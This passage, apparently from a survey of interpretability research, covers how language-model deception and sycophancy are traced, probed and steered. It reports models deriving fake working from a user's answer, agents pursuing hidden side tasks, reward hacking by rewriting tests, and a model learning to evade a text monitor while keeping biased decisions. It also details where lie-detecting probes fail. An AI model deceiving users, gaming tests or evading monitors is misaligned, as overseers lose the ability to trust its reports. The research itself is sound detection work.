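Error nodes mark the part of the computation that the graph leaves unexplained. They have no inputs, so the circuit can't be traced back past them. When Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a harmful request in scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and they couldn't trace why the model refused. They got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases come from those successes. They also think the method would very likely miss important safety-relevant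 computation. A graph with no sign of deception is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

### Why the model picked that option

Fixing the attention patterns leaves another gap. Attention heads move information between tokens, and a graph with fixed patterns shows what they moved but not why. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. According to the graph, the model answered B because a head had brought forward information from the letter B. The graph leaves out the interesting part, which is how the model chose B over A and C.

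Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled much of this gap. A head gives each earlier position a score, and positions with higher scores get more of its attention. The researchers used SAE features to split the score into contributions from pairs of features:

score(q, k) = Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ(q) fⱼ(k) (vᵢ · W vⱼ) + constant and error terms

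The query position q is where the model is about to write, the key position k is a position it might draw on, and W contains the head's weights. As before, f is a feature's activity and v its direction. In the war question, "correct answer" features on 1945 paired with features at the end of the prompt that represent the need to answer a multiple-choice question, which raised the score for 1945. The researchers confirmed the mechanism by suppressing the "correct answer" features on 1945 and adding them to other options.

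### Wrong answers to harmful questions

Anthropic's preliminary study from November 2025 used this method to explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy on 129 two-choice questions fell from 100% to 48.1% when the user stated a harmful intent. Guessing would give about 50%, so the score alone isn't enough to tell whether the model misled the user on half the questions or could no longer identify the right answer to most of them.

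In the harmful context, the model still seemed to treat the right answer as true. The "correct answer" feature, used as a stand-in for belief, was weaker than usual, but in 93% of cases it was still more active on the right option than on the wrong one. However, the attention heads that normally select the answer no longer reliably attended to the right option, so the problem arose by that stage rather than from a later component reversing the right answer.

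The third explanation, that refusal features were interfering with those heads, fitted best. One feature stood out. In other contexts, it is active when an assistant notices harm in a request and offers a safer alternative, and the researchers named it "refuse and redirect". At the answer-selecting heads, it paired with harm-detection features on the options and lowered those options' attention scores. In one such head, the pair's effect was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. The refusal feature had almost no direct interaction with the "correct answer" features. Apparently it shifts attention away from whatever looks harmful, which in these questions is often the right answer.

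An example with invented numbers shows how this could scramble a choice. Suppose the right option scores 3 and the wrong one 1. Attention shares depend on the exponentials of the scores, so if these were the only two positions, the right option would get e³ / (e³ + e¹), or 88%, of the attention. If the harm pairing lowers the right option's score by 2.5 and the wrong one's by 0.4, the scores become 0.5 and 0.6, and the right option's share drops to just under half.

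Turning down the refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%. Turning it down only in the query input to some middle-layer attention heads worked equally well, which is good evidence that the effect runs through attention. The evidence on harm detection fits this account less well. Lowering the harm feature on the right option should also have restored the answer, but it didn't consistently. Raising it on the wrong option improved accuracy to 81%. The researchers suggest that the model may detect harm with many features across many layers, so lowering one leaves the others in place. Part of the interaction also involved error terms that they couldn't interpret.

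This looks more like a safeguard interfering with a lookup than a plan to mislead. The two options often received similar attention, and the researchers found no step at which the model decided to give a false answer, though they can't rule one out because they didn't trace everything that activates the refusal feature. Either way, the user gets a false answer with no warning, which is worse than an open refusal.

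The base model, before it was trained as an assistant, answered all 129 questions correctly even with the harmful statements, so the later training must have introduced the effect or brought it out. The refusal feature also had similar interactions when a user listed medical symptoms and when a user asked for a fake invoice, so the mechanism may be more general.

Another withheld answer seems to have had a different cause. In an example from Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, a Claude model plays a preschool student. Features for young children lead to features for role-playing as a child, which boost "I don't know", although the model can ordinarily answer the question. If withholding can come from playing a child as well as from detecting harm, turning down the refusal feature would probably fix only some cases.

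### Working backwards from the user's answer

Lindsey and colleagues found a possible circuit for sycophancy by giving Claude 3.5 Haiku a maths problem. The model had to find cos(23423), which it can't compute directly, and multiply it by 5. The user claimed to have worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8. The attribution graph showed that it had got this number by combining the user's 4 with the coming multiplication by 5 (4 ÷ 5 = 0.8). This is close to the real cosine, which is about 0.755 in radians, but the working was misleading because it presented a number derived from the user's answer as a step towards that answer.

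Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the model's working consistently led to the new answer. On a similar problem using the square root of 0.64, which the model can compute, it answered correctly whatever the user suggested.

The graph doesn't show why the model used the suggestion. Lindsey and colleagues conjecture that features for sycophancy or for using hints might be involved, but their graphs held attention fixed, so they couldn't show this. Someone who can't do a calculation might reasonably take another person's answer as evidence, with no wish to please. Attributing the 4 to a textbook instead of the user would help distinguish this from sycophancy. The researchers also chose an artificial problem and had a good idea of what they would find, which is much easier than auditing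 a model for unknown faults.

A false answer can also come from a circuit unrelated to the user's wishes. When the same model was asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it gave the title of a famous paper that he didn't write. By default, "can't answer" features are active when a user asks a question, and "known answer" features suppress them when the subject is familiar. Karpathy's name was familiar enough to activate some "known answer" features, even though the model couldn't correctly name one of his papers. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. By the definition used here, the false answer was a mistake rather than a deception.

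### Attention heads that carry the user's opinion

Attribution graphs cover one prompt at a time. Several studies of sycophancy have instead looked for attention heads that matter across hundreds of prompts, often by activation patching, or copying activations from one run of a model into another. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) patched whole layers. It reports that copying late-layer activations from a run without the user's opinion into a run that included the opinion cut sycophancy in a Llama model by 36%, and that copying in the other direction raised sycophancy to 47%.

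Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, examined individual attention heads in three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used multiple-choice science questions that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong when the user suggested a wrong answer, for example by writing "I believe the answer is (B)". For 32.8% of the questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reliably answered correctly on its own, at least one wrong opinion changed its answer.

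A head that affects the final answer may only be fetching the answer the model is about to give. To separate such heads from those that carry the user's opinion, the researchers made a second version of each question, with no stated opinion and the letters of two options swapped. The swap changed the correct letter, so it affected what the first kind of head had to do but not the second. In the Llama model, heads from layer 17 onwards mattered in both versions, while a few earlier heads mattered only when the user had stated an opinion.

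Patching the outputs of four of these "opinion heads", out of 1,024 heads in the model, reduced sycophancy from 100% to 13.5%. The starting rate was 100% because the researchers had kept only questions that the model answered sycophantically. Switching off a single opinion head raised accuracy under pressure by up to 44 percentage points and lowered accuracy on plain questions by at most 6 points. In the other two models, the opinion signal was spread over more heads.

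Eight of the ten most influential early heads remained in the top ten when the questions had no answer options, when the user objected only after the model had answered, and when the user described the wrong answer without naming it. But only four remained when the user simply asked "Are you sure?" Several of the heads specific to this case carried the model's original correct answer, apparently to suppress it. An edit aimed at the opinion heads could therefore leave a model that still gives in when a user expresses vague doubt.

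Most of the opinion heads were already influential in the base model. Later training more than doubled the average effect of the strongest ten but left the answer-fetching heads almost unchanged. This is promising for reducing sycophancy, but the researchers tested only wrong opinions. If these heads carry any opinion the user states, removing them would presumably also make the model ignore users who are right.

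Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, studied the "Are you sure?" case in two smaller models. A probe on Gemma-3-4B's residual stream detected sycophancy with 99.6% accuracy, but steering a small set of middle-layer attention heads worked better than steering the residual stream. Steering the heads cut the rate at which Gemma abandoned correct answers from 40.7% to 34.4%, and the rate for Llama-3.2-3B from 51.7% to 25.0%. Telling the models to stay truthful also helped. In Llama, it raised accuracy after the challenge from 37.2% to 48.2%, almost matching the 49.3% with steering.

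*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) tested 96 attention heads on three kinds of sycophancy and found 26 that mattered substantially more for one kind, but none specific to either of the others. The researchers found the head most specific to sycophancy only by removing heads, because its attention pattern didn't reveal its importance.

### An internal sign that the user is wrong

A sycophantic model might not register that the user is wrong, or it might register the error and agree anyway. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) argues for the second explanation. In each of twelve open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, Pandey ranked the attention heads twice, first by how much their output differed between right and wrong user opinions, then by how much it differed between true and false statements. The two rankings shared 40% to 87% of their top heads.

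Switching off the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on factual statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. These heads seem to help the model resist a false opinion, whereas Chen and colleagues' opinion heads help the opinion prevail. Removing the two groups has opposite effects, so calling both "sycophancy heads" would be misleading. Pandey also reports unchanged accuracy in Qwen3-8B, but it was 50% before and after, no better than guessing, so it can't show that the model's knowledge survived.

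Kamath and colleagues found attention heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that could supply such a signal. Some respond when a statement fits the facts, such as a banana being yellow, and others respond when it doesn't. The same heads also helped check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. Changing the input to these heads made the model reject a true statement about a banana.

This evidence still doesn't establish that a model "knows" the user is wrong. Pandey uses "lying" to mean a measurable difference between true and false statements, not an intention. The overlap was often smaller when the model was explicitly told to state a falsehood, ranging from 25% to 74% of the top heads across seven models. None of these experiments tested a model that chose to deceive someone for reasons of its own.

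The error signal can also remain after most of the behaviour has gone. Meta changed only the later training between Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B. Sycophancy on Pandey's test fell from 39% to 3.5%, but most of the shared heads remained. Removing the direction associated with sycophancy from the residual stream raised the rate by 27 percentage points in the newer model, compared with 10.5 in the older one. A model can therefore pass a sycophancy test and still have internal components that someone could use to bring the behaviour back by editing the model.

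### Backup components

Replacing the outputs of the shared heads with their averages didn't have the effect in the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models that it had in Mistral-7B. Pandey attributes this to redundancy, where other components can do the same job. Some may already do it alongside the shared heads, and others may start only when those heads stop.

Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, found clear signs of the second kind in two smaller models. They identified sets of features that the models needed to refuse harmful requests, but well over half of these features were inactive during ordinary refusals. The inactive features activated only after the researchers suppressed others, and the models refused much more often if the researchers didn't suppress these features too. Interpretability researchers call this the hydra effect, after the monster that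 grows new heads.

Testing components one at a time can mislead when they compensate for one another, as the introspection features did. Suppose component A normally produces a lie and component B takes over only if A fails. Removing either one alone doesn't stop the lie, because the other still produces it, so both would have to be removed. Attribution graphs don't solve the problem, since by default they include only active features and B is inactive while A works.

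Kamath and colleagues suspect they saw the same effect in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To stop the model from repeating a name that had appeared earlier in a text, they had to change the inputs to between 3% and 10% of its attention heads. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, so that none could compensate, they needed to change fewer than half as many. Freezing the rest of the model gives a cleaner measure of what a component contributes, but when a developer turns that component down in a working model, the others may compensate.

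## Testing detectors on labelled lies

When components can stand in for one another, it is hard to stop a lie by turning one of them down, but a probe may still detect it. The probe only needs the model's activations to differ consistently between lies and honest answers. Researchers test probes on answers they have labelled as lies or as honest. The best recent probes get very high scores, but the scores depend heavily on the kind of lie, and some of the labelled lies may not be lies.

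### How to build a deception probe

Probes for truth came first. In 2022, Burns and colleagues looked for a direction in a model's activations that tracks truth, without using labels. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers to predict from a model's activations whether a statement was true. According to *Beyond Liars' Bench*, linear probes of this kind often fail when a sentence such as "The sky is blue" is negated. They also don't distinguish lies from honest mistakes.

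The usual starting point for deception probes is *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, a safety lab. Cooney, Africa and Irving rebuilt the probe at the UK's AI Security Institute in *Did you lie?* (2026). They put an instruction before each of a set of facts, telling the model either to be honest or to deceive. They cut off the last five words of the fact and recorded the activations at one layer on the last five remaining tokens. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes the original probe slightly differently, as using activations from every token of the fact except the last five. The wording of a fact doesn't depend on the instruction, so the probe has to rely on what the instruction changes inside the model.

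A logistic regression, the standard linear classifier, then learns the probe's w and b from the two sets. To score a new reply, the researchers compute a number for each token and take the average:

S = (1/n) Σ (w · hₜ + b), summed over tokens t = 1 to n

Here n is the number of tokens in the reply and hₜ is the activation at token t. Averaging stops a single odd token from triggering the detector, but it can also make the detector miss a short lie. If one token scores 4 and the other 39 score 0, the average is only 0.1.

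Finally, the researchers set the probe's threshold. They run the probe on replies to ordinary requests, assume those replies are honest, and choose the score that only 1% of them exceed.

### A catch rate that fell from 96% to 73%

Researchers usually summarise a probe's performance with its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. A probe with an AUROC below 0.5 tends to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

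Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probe on Llama 3.3 70B. In one test the model played a deceptive character, and in another it played a trading bot that could hide an insider tip from its boss. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999. The reported catch rate was at least 96% at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

Cooney and colleagues could reproduce that catch rate only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The method is supposed to average the token scores within each ordinary reply, then set the threshold at the score that 1% of those replies exceed. The code instead pooled the tokens from all the replies and set the threshold at the score that 1% of tokens exceed. Pooling gives long replies more weight than short ones, so the share of replies flagged can differ from 1%. With the threshold corrected, the catch rate on the role-playing test fell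 from 96% to 73.2%. This drop means the corrected threshold was higher, so the original one must have flagged more than 1% of ordinary replies.

The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so this mistake leaves it unchanged. For the same reason, the AUROC is a poor guide to how well a probe would work as an alarm. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsification by AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. The probe caught 56.8% of the runs with falsification at a false-alarm rate of 2%, but only 18.9% at a rate of 1%.

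The agents in that test ran on Google's Gemini, but the probe read the activations of another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed a replay of what Gemini had done. The probe can't have been detecting anything about Gemini's beliefs that didn't show in the transcript, so it was in effect a way of reading the text that took little compute.

### Other kinds of lie

A probe trained on instructed lies may learn to recognise the instruction rather than the lie. *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar et al., 2025) tests how far probes generalise, using lies that differ in the model's reason for lying and in what the lie is about. Existing detectors performed close to chance in many settings.

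*Beyond Liars' Bench* repeats part of the exercise with Mistral-Small-3.1-24B and four of the original test sets. In the first, a prompt tells the model to convince the user of something false, such as that it is human. In the second, the model has learnt the user's gender through extra training and denies knowing it. The other two involve a harmful context, such as helping to make a biological weapon. The model picks a wrong answer in one and denies knowing how to do something in the other. The table gives AUROCs for an ordinary linear probe at two depths in the model. The last column is for a probe trained on half of the same test set and tested on the other half.

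| What the model lies about | Linear probe, a fifth of the way through | Linear probe, two-thirds through | Probe trained on the same lies, two-thirds through |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Knowing the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a hazardous question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Knowing how to do a hazardous task | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The last column shows that the activations contain information that separates the lies from the honest answers, but the ordinary probe uses the wrong direction for most of the lies. The probes in the last column may have picked up something incidental to each test set, such as the subject of the questions, so their near-perfect scores don't establish that each kind of lie has its own clean signal. They also used the model's activations after a follow-up question about whether it had been deceptive, while the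 ordinary probe used activations from the reply itself.

A high catch rate can be misleading. On the hazardous questions, the shallower linear probe caught 96% of the lies, but its AUROC of 0.64 means it must also have flagged roughly a third or more of the honest answers.

The probe in the bottom row did worse than chance. A probe that had learnt nothing would score about 0.5, but this one ranked the honest answer as more deceptive about 86% of the time. *The Truth Was Never Gone* suggests one way a truth probe could come out backwards. If researchers train the probe only on situations in which the model is supposed to answer truthfully, the true answer is always the expected answer, so they can't tell from the training data which of the two the probe has learnt. If the task later calls for a false answer, a probe for the expected answer will label the lie as true. The paper cites scores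 of 0.374 for prompted deception and 0.261 after a round of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results. Somebody looking at those scores might conclude that the model no longer represented the truth, when the probe may never have been measuring it.

This might explain the bottom row of the table, but that is a guess, since the probes there had different training data. The paper's own attempts to generalise had mixed success. An apparent difference between models that learnt to deceive through rewards and models instructed to deceive didn't reappear in other model families.

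The choice of training examples matters a lot. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the wording of the instructions used to create the contrast explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, far more than the choice of layer or the way of pooling tokens. Picking the single best probe for all types of deception improved the AUROC by 0.032 on average, while picking the best one for each type improved it by 0.108. The larger gain comes from choosing with hindsight, but experiments on synthetic data suggest that developers can get some of it if they know in advance what kind of deception to expect. Presumably they usually don't know, which makes choosing a probe harder.

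### When the label is wrong

All these scores depend on the labels being right. Each label is a claim about what the model believes, and Smith and colleagues argue that such claims are often unreliable.

Many tests get a model to lie by giving it a part to play. In one prompt from the MASK benchmark, the model is a secret service agent who has to tell the President whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a scene in which the agent snaps to attention, keeps a calm face and assures the President that the documents are safe. MASK would count this as dishonest, but an actor who says false things on stage isn't lying to the audience, and there is some evidence that Gemini treated the prompt as fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would be likely to write such prompts, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, which tested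 eight earlier probes on personas that contradict the facts, also reports failures on role-play.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Alibaba's Qwen, and found it very difficult to get it to say otherwise. But with the MASK prompts, telling it to stop role-playing nearly always brought back its usual identity. If Gemini has accepted that it is Qwen, then "I am Qwen" is an honest mistake, and a lie detector should not flag it. This matters for the first row of the table above, which uses similar prompts.

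The hazardous questions have a different problem. In an early version of that test, the user said that a right answer would help to create a biological weapon and asked for a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter, followed by an explanation that the error was deliberate, which is an odd form of refusal that deceives nobody. Cooney and colleagues later checked the published version for Llama 3.3 70B, using a model trained not to refuse harmful questions. The checking model's answer differed from the one marked as correct in 34% of the samples labelled as lies, compared with 13% of those labelled as honest. The checking model also makes mistakes, but their spot checks of the underlying questions found a similar rate of errors.

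One response is to label lies using the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its answer. If the model writes "I do know this, but I should deny it", the label is fairly safe. Smith and colleagues think this is sound for current models but incomplete. A test built this way contains only lies that are explicit in the model's reasoning, so it can't show whether a detector would catch any others.

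Cooney and colleagues trained models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and kept only the lies that were visible in the chain of thought. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5. A language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the test included only lies visible in that reasoning. The Apollo-style probe scored 0.52, and a probe trained on the model's answers to "did you lie?" scored 0.65. When the same base models were prompted to lie, the two probes scored 0.85 and 0.81.

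The Apollo-style probe failed partly because of its threshold. Its AUROC on these models was 0.75, so its scores still carried some information about which answers were lies. But the threshold came from ordinary chats and didn't suit these conversations, so applying it discarded nearly all of that information. The models' training wasn't the only cause either, since the probe did no better than chance when a prompt told an unmodified model to keep the gender secret. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 in that test.

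The same study has more encouraging results for prompted lies about trivia. Across 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all the detectors tended to work better on more capable models, with rank correlations from 0.41 to 0.71. More capable models may represent more clearly whether they are being honest, which would help detection if it also applied to unprompted lies.

### Detecting known falsehoods instead

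Another response to the labelling problem is to detect only knowing falsehoods, which are statements that the model itself believes to be false, instead of the intention to deceive. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. In most of its training data, the conversation contains the evidence of what the model believes. For example, if a tool has just reported that a file is missing and the model says that the file is there, the statement can be labelled without knowing the model's motives. Smith and colleagues had thought the same target promising, but pointed out that role-play and shifting beliefs cause problems for it too.

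Hollinsworth and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI assembled 163,016 labelled transcripts from 28 sources. They built about three-quarters of them by adding a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a true or false reply to existing conversations. "No" is a lie after an honest answer, and "Yes" is a lie after a dishonest one, so the probe can't succeed just by associating either word with lying. A check by another language model put the rate of wrong labels at 0.74%.

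They also used larger probes. Their most flexible one is a small transformer that reads six layers and all the tokens of the last exchange together, where the Apollo-style probe reads one layer and averages. And they changed how they take the reading. After a reply, they insert a question about honesty, put the answer "Yes" in the model's mouth and score it, then do the same with "No". The final score is the difference between the two:

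contrast = score after the denial − score after the admission

In an invented example, the subject of an honest conversation about fraud might raise both scores, to 0.8 and 0.7, which gives a contrast of 0.1. After a lie in a bland conversation, the scores might be 0.6 and 0.1, which gives a contrast of 0.5. A threshold on the contrast would flag the lie first, whereas a threshold on either score alone would flag the honest conversation first.

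The main test used agents that had a normal task and secret instructions to do something else the user hadn't asked for. On a set of 14 such scenarios called SHADE-Arena, the best probe detected the steps that served the hidden task with an AUROC of 0.987. The best text monitor, a language model that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning, had an AUROC of 0.977. The gap was much wider at a false-alarm rate of 1%, where one probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of these steps than a text monitor running on Kimi K3, a strong open-weight model. The probes also cost far less to run. They were still improving when the researchers ran out of training data, so more data would probably help.

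Three details make these results look somewhat better than a developer should expect in practice. The researchers set each detector's threshold on the test data, which guarantees a 1% false-alarm rate on that data but not on new traffic. On the longer tasks of a second test, BashArena, they had to ask specifically about "a hidden side task" to keep false alarms down, and a developer won't always know what to ask. The text monitors that run on leading commercial models did badly because the providers' safety filters blocked many requests. Hollinsworth and colleagues also say that false positives may be a challenge in realistic use.

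In these tests, the researchers insert the denial instead of having the agent write it, so the probe picks up how the model processes a false statement about its own recent actions. That may be the better design for a monitor, because it works even if the agent says nothing about what it has done. But the tests aren't evidence that the probe detects lies as the model composes them.

Another of their tests comes closer to that, using models developed in China that give false answers to politically sensitive questions without being told to lie. All the probes had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on these answers, except on the smallest model. However, the researchers kept only answers that another model judged almost certainly deceptive or almost certainly truthful, which left out the hard cases. It is also unclear whether such a model is concealing what it believes or repeating a trained response.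 Cooney and colleagues had found probes weak on models with planted goals. The new probes had a median AUROC of 0.908 on such models, but simply measuring how strongly a model leaned towards admitting the lie did as well, at 0.913.

Smith and colleagues also recommend studying agents whose actions can contradict their words. Reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored, is one suitable behaviour. For example, a model might rewrite the tests so that a broken program passes. Altered tests leave a record, which makes labelling easier. But reward hacking is not the same as lying. A model that rewrites the tests and tells the user it did so has hacked the reward without deceiving anyone, and a model can lie when no score is at stake.

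*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) trains one version of a model on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking, then builds a monitor from SAE features of both. Such a monitor could detect which version is writing rather than whether it is hacking, so it needs testing on a single model that sometimes hacks and sometimes doesn't. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite two other studies from 2026 in which probes showed promise at detecting reward hacking. One is from Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in interpretability tools.

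### SAE features against plain probes

Probes of this kind read the raw activations. A detector based on SAE features could in principle work better, because a probe that uses only a few meaningful features is less able to fit incidental patterns in the training data. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of this idea. Their task was detecting harmful requests rather than lies, but the comparison applies to detection in general.

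They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B with about 4,000 harmful and harmless requests, some disguised with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They then tested the probes on requests from new sources and on new jailbreaks. They also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to put a dangerous question into capital letters without answering it.

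A plain linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC above 0.999 even on the new material. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the plain probe on new material, where the researchers had expected SAEs to do better. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half of the gap. Part of the problem was that the SAEs lost information. When a linear probe read the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation, its AUROC on the new material was 0.048 lower, or 0.039 lower with the improved SAE.

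The SAEs did help the researchers find a flaw in their data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, and it separated them because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers fixed the data, which also helped the plain probe and made the comparison a little unfair to the SAEs. They think they could have found the flaw by other means, but aren't sure they would have.

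Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected in an exchange about the post that this wasn't a fair test of SAEs. Even a perfect SAE might not give better probes, because the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on only a few concepts. Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind team, replied that harmful intent is a concept people care about, and that such a large gap implies the SAEs hadn't found the right concepts. Both points seem right. The result is little evidence of whether SAEs are good for discovering unexpected things in a model, which Nanda also thought was their best use. But it is a clear reason to start with a plain probe when researchers can already label what they want to detect.

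*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) covers a wide variety of datasets. The DeepMind team summarise its findings as broadly the same as their own, with sparse probes winning only rarely, mostly when many of the labels were wrong. They also mention that Apollo Research found plain probes better than SAE probes for detecting deceptive behaviour. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority. Their later strategy statement, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, recommends trying the simplest methods first, including probes and reading the chain of thought, and designing new ones only when those have failed.

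### Ninety-five real alerts among ten thousand

Even an accurate probe produces mostly false alarms if lies are rare. Suppose a model writes a million replies and 100 of them are deceptive. A probe that catches 95% of lies flags 95 of these. If its false-alarm rate is 1%, it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 honest replies. Fewer than 1% of the 10,094 alerts are for real lies.

At the 18.9% catch rate in *AgentDecept*, the same traffic would produce 19 real alerts and 9,999 false ones. If one reply in a hundred were deceptive, the first probe would give 9,500 real alerts and 9,900 false ones, which is a usable alarm. A probe's usefulness therefore depends on how often the model lies, which nobody knows in advance.

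In the original example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, with no loss of detection, for half of the alerts to be real. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also makes the detector miss more lies, as the fall in detection from 56.8% to 18.9% shows. A false-alarm rate of 0.01% is also hard to measure, because it means one false alarm in every 10,000 honest replies, and many test sets are smaller than that.

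The problem is worse for agents if the probe checks every step. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per step, an honest run of 50 steps would have a 39% chance of setting off at least one alarm if the errors were independent. The true figure is probably lower, because whatever confuses the probe at one step is likely to be there at the next.

A probe can still be useful as a first filter. In the million-reply example, it cuts the number of replies that need checking by 99% and misses only five lies. A slower and more expensive monitor, or a person, could then examine the flagged replies. Developers who use probes in live systems can treat an alert as a reason to look closer, but it would be much harder to defend blocking a user or accusing a model of lying because of one alert.

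Penalising a model during training whenever the detector flags it can remove the signal and leave the behaviour. Smith and colleagues describe an experiment in which one copy of a model summarised loan applications and another copy decided on them. The training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learnt to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries in more critical language, so the decisions stayed biased without triggering the penalty. That monitor read text, but training against a probe that reads the model's activations could go wrong in the same way. Smith and colleagues couldn't say whether a deception detector ought to flag the final model, because the model may have been hiding the applicants' nationality on purpose or may just have learnt to write harshly about some of them.

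## Turning a trait up or down

Steering along a direction can test whether it controls a behaviour, which even a perfect detection score can't establish. Researchers have mostly tried steering on traits that appear in many kinds of conversation, such as sycophancy. They usually find the direction with the difference-of-averages method.

### What a difference of averages contains

When researchers subtract the average activation on candid replies from the average on flattering ones, anything the two sets share cancels out. Suppose an activation has only three numbers, which track flattery, length and subject. If the flattering replies average (5, 4, 7) and the candid ones (1, 2, 7), the difference is (4, 2, 0). The subject cancels out, but some length remains because the flattering replies were also longer. Adding this direction to the model's activations would therefore make it wordier as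 well as more flattering.

Later work followed two approaches introduced in 2023. Zou and colleagues proposed representation engineering, a broad programme of reading and changing concepts in a model's activations. Rimsky and colleagues introduced contrastive activation addition (CAA), which finds a direction by averaging the difference in activations between opposite answers to the same questions. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) used CAA to get a sycophancy direction from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers.

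The choice of example text makes a large difference to the direction found for a trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) compares directions for the same personas built from descriptions, dialogues and narration. The overlap between them was below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same direction.

You can also compute a difference of averages between any two sets, including two random ones. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, asked two small models trivia questions and objected to their correct answers. The models switched to a wrong answer a little over 40% of the time. The researchers then searched the activations just before the second answer for a direction that would separate giving in from holding firm. In a pilot with 52 conversations and 1,536 dimensions, they found one with an AUROC of 0.81. On questions they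 hadn't used to build it, its AUROC was 0.53, close to guessing. With so many dimensions and so few examples, the method can find a direction that separates its own data under almost any labelling.

Even with more data, the direction's best AUROC on unseen questions was 0.58 in the Qwen model and 0.55 in the Llama model, although the same procedure perfectly detected whether the user had objected. Aamir and Bin Adil had decided to try steering only if the AUROC reached 0.70, so they never tried it. Their models have at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the signal may lie elsewhere in the model, since Genadi and colleagues had more success with attention heads than with the residual stream.

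### From a trait's description to a vector

Chen, Arditi and colleagues automated the search in *Persona Vectors* (2025). Given a trait's name and a short description, a language model writes opposing instructions, such as to flatter the user or to be candid, and questions likely to bring out the trait. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of instruction. A judge model scores the answers, and their pipeline discards those that don't follow the instruction. The pipeline then averages the activations over all the tokens of each answer and takes the difference between the two sets to get one vector for each layer, as described in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), which reuses the method.

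The pipeline doesn't need much data. *Persona Matters* (2026), which also reuses it, has five versions of each instruction and 20 questions per trait. The original paper focused on evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making things up). *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) has since extended the method to 53 traits.

A persona vector could have the same weakness as probes trained on instructed lies. It might represent acting sycophantic when told to, rather than flattering a user unprompted. Steering is a reasonable way to check, because a vector that captured only the instruction shouldn't have much effect on unprompted flattery.

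Chen, Arditi and colleagues also used the vectors to flag training data. If a dataset's example replies extend unusually far along the sycophancy vector, fine-tuning on them will probably make the model more sycophantic. A developer can check for this before training starts.

### Steering during use and during training

Inference-time steering subtracts a persona vector whenever the model writes. Preventative steering instead adds the vector during fine-tuning and stops adding it afterwards. Adding a sycophancy vector during fine-tuning can prevent sycophancy because fine-tuning changes the weights only as far as the training examples require. Suppose that fitting the examples takes a reading of 4 along the vector. If the steering supplies 3, the weights need to supply only 1, and only that 1 remains when the steering stops.

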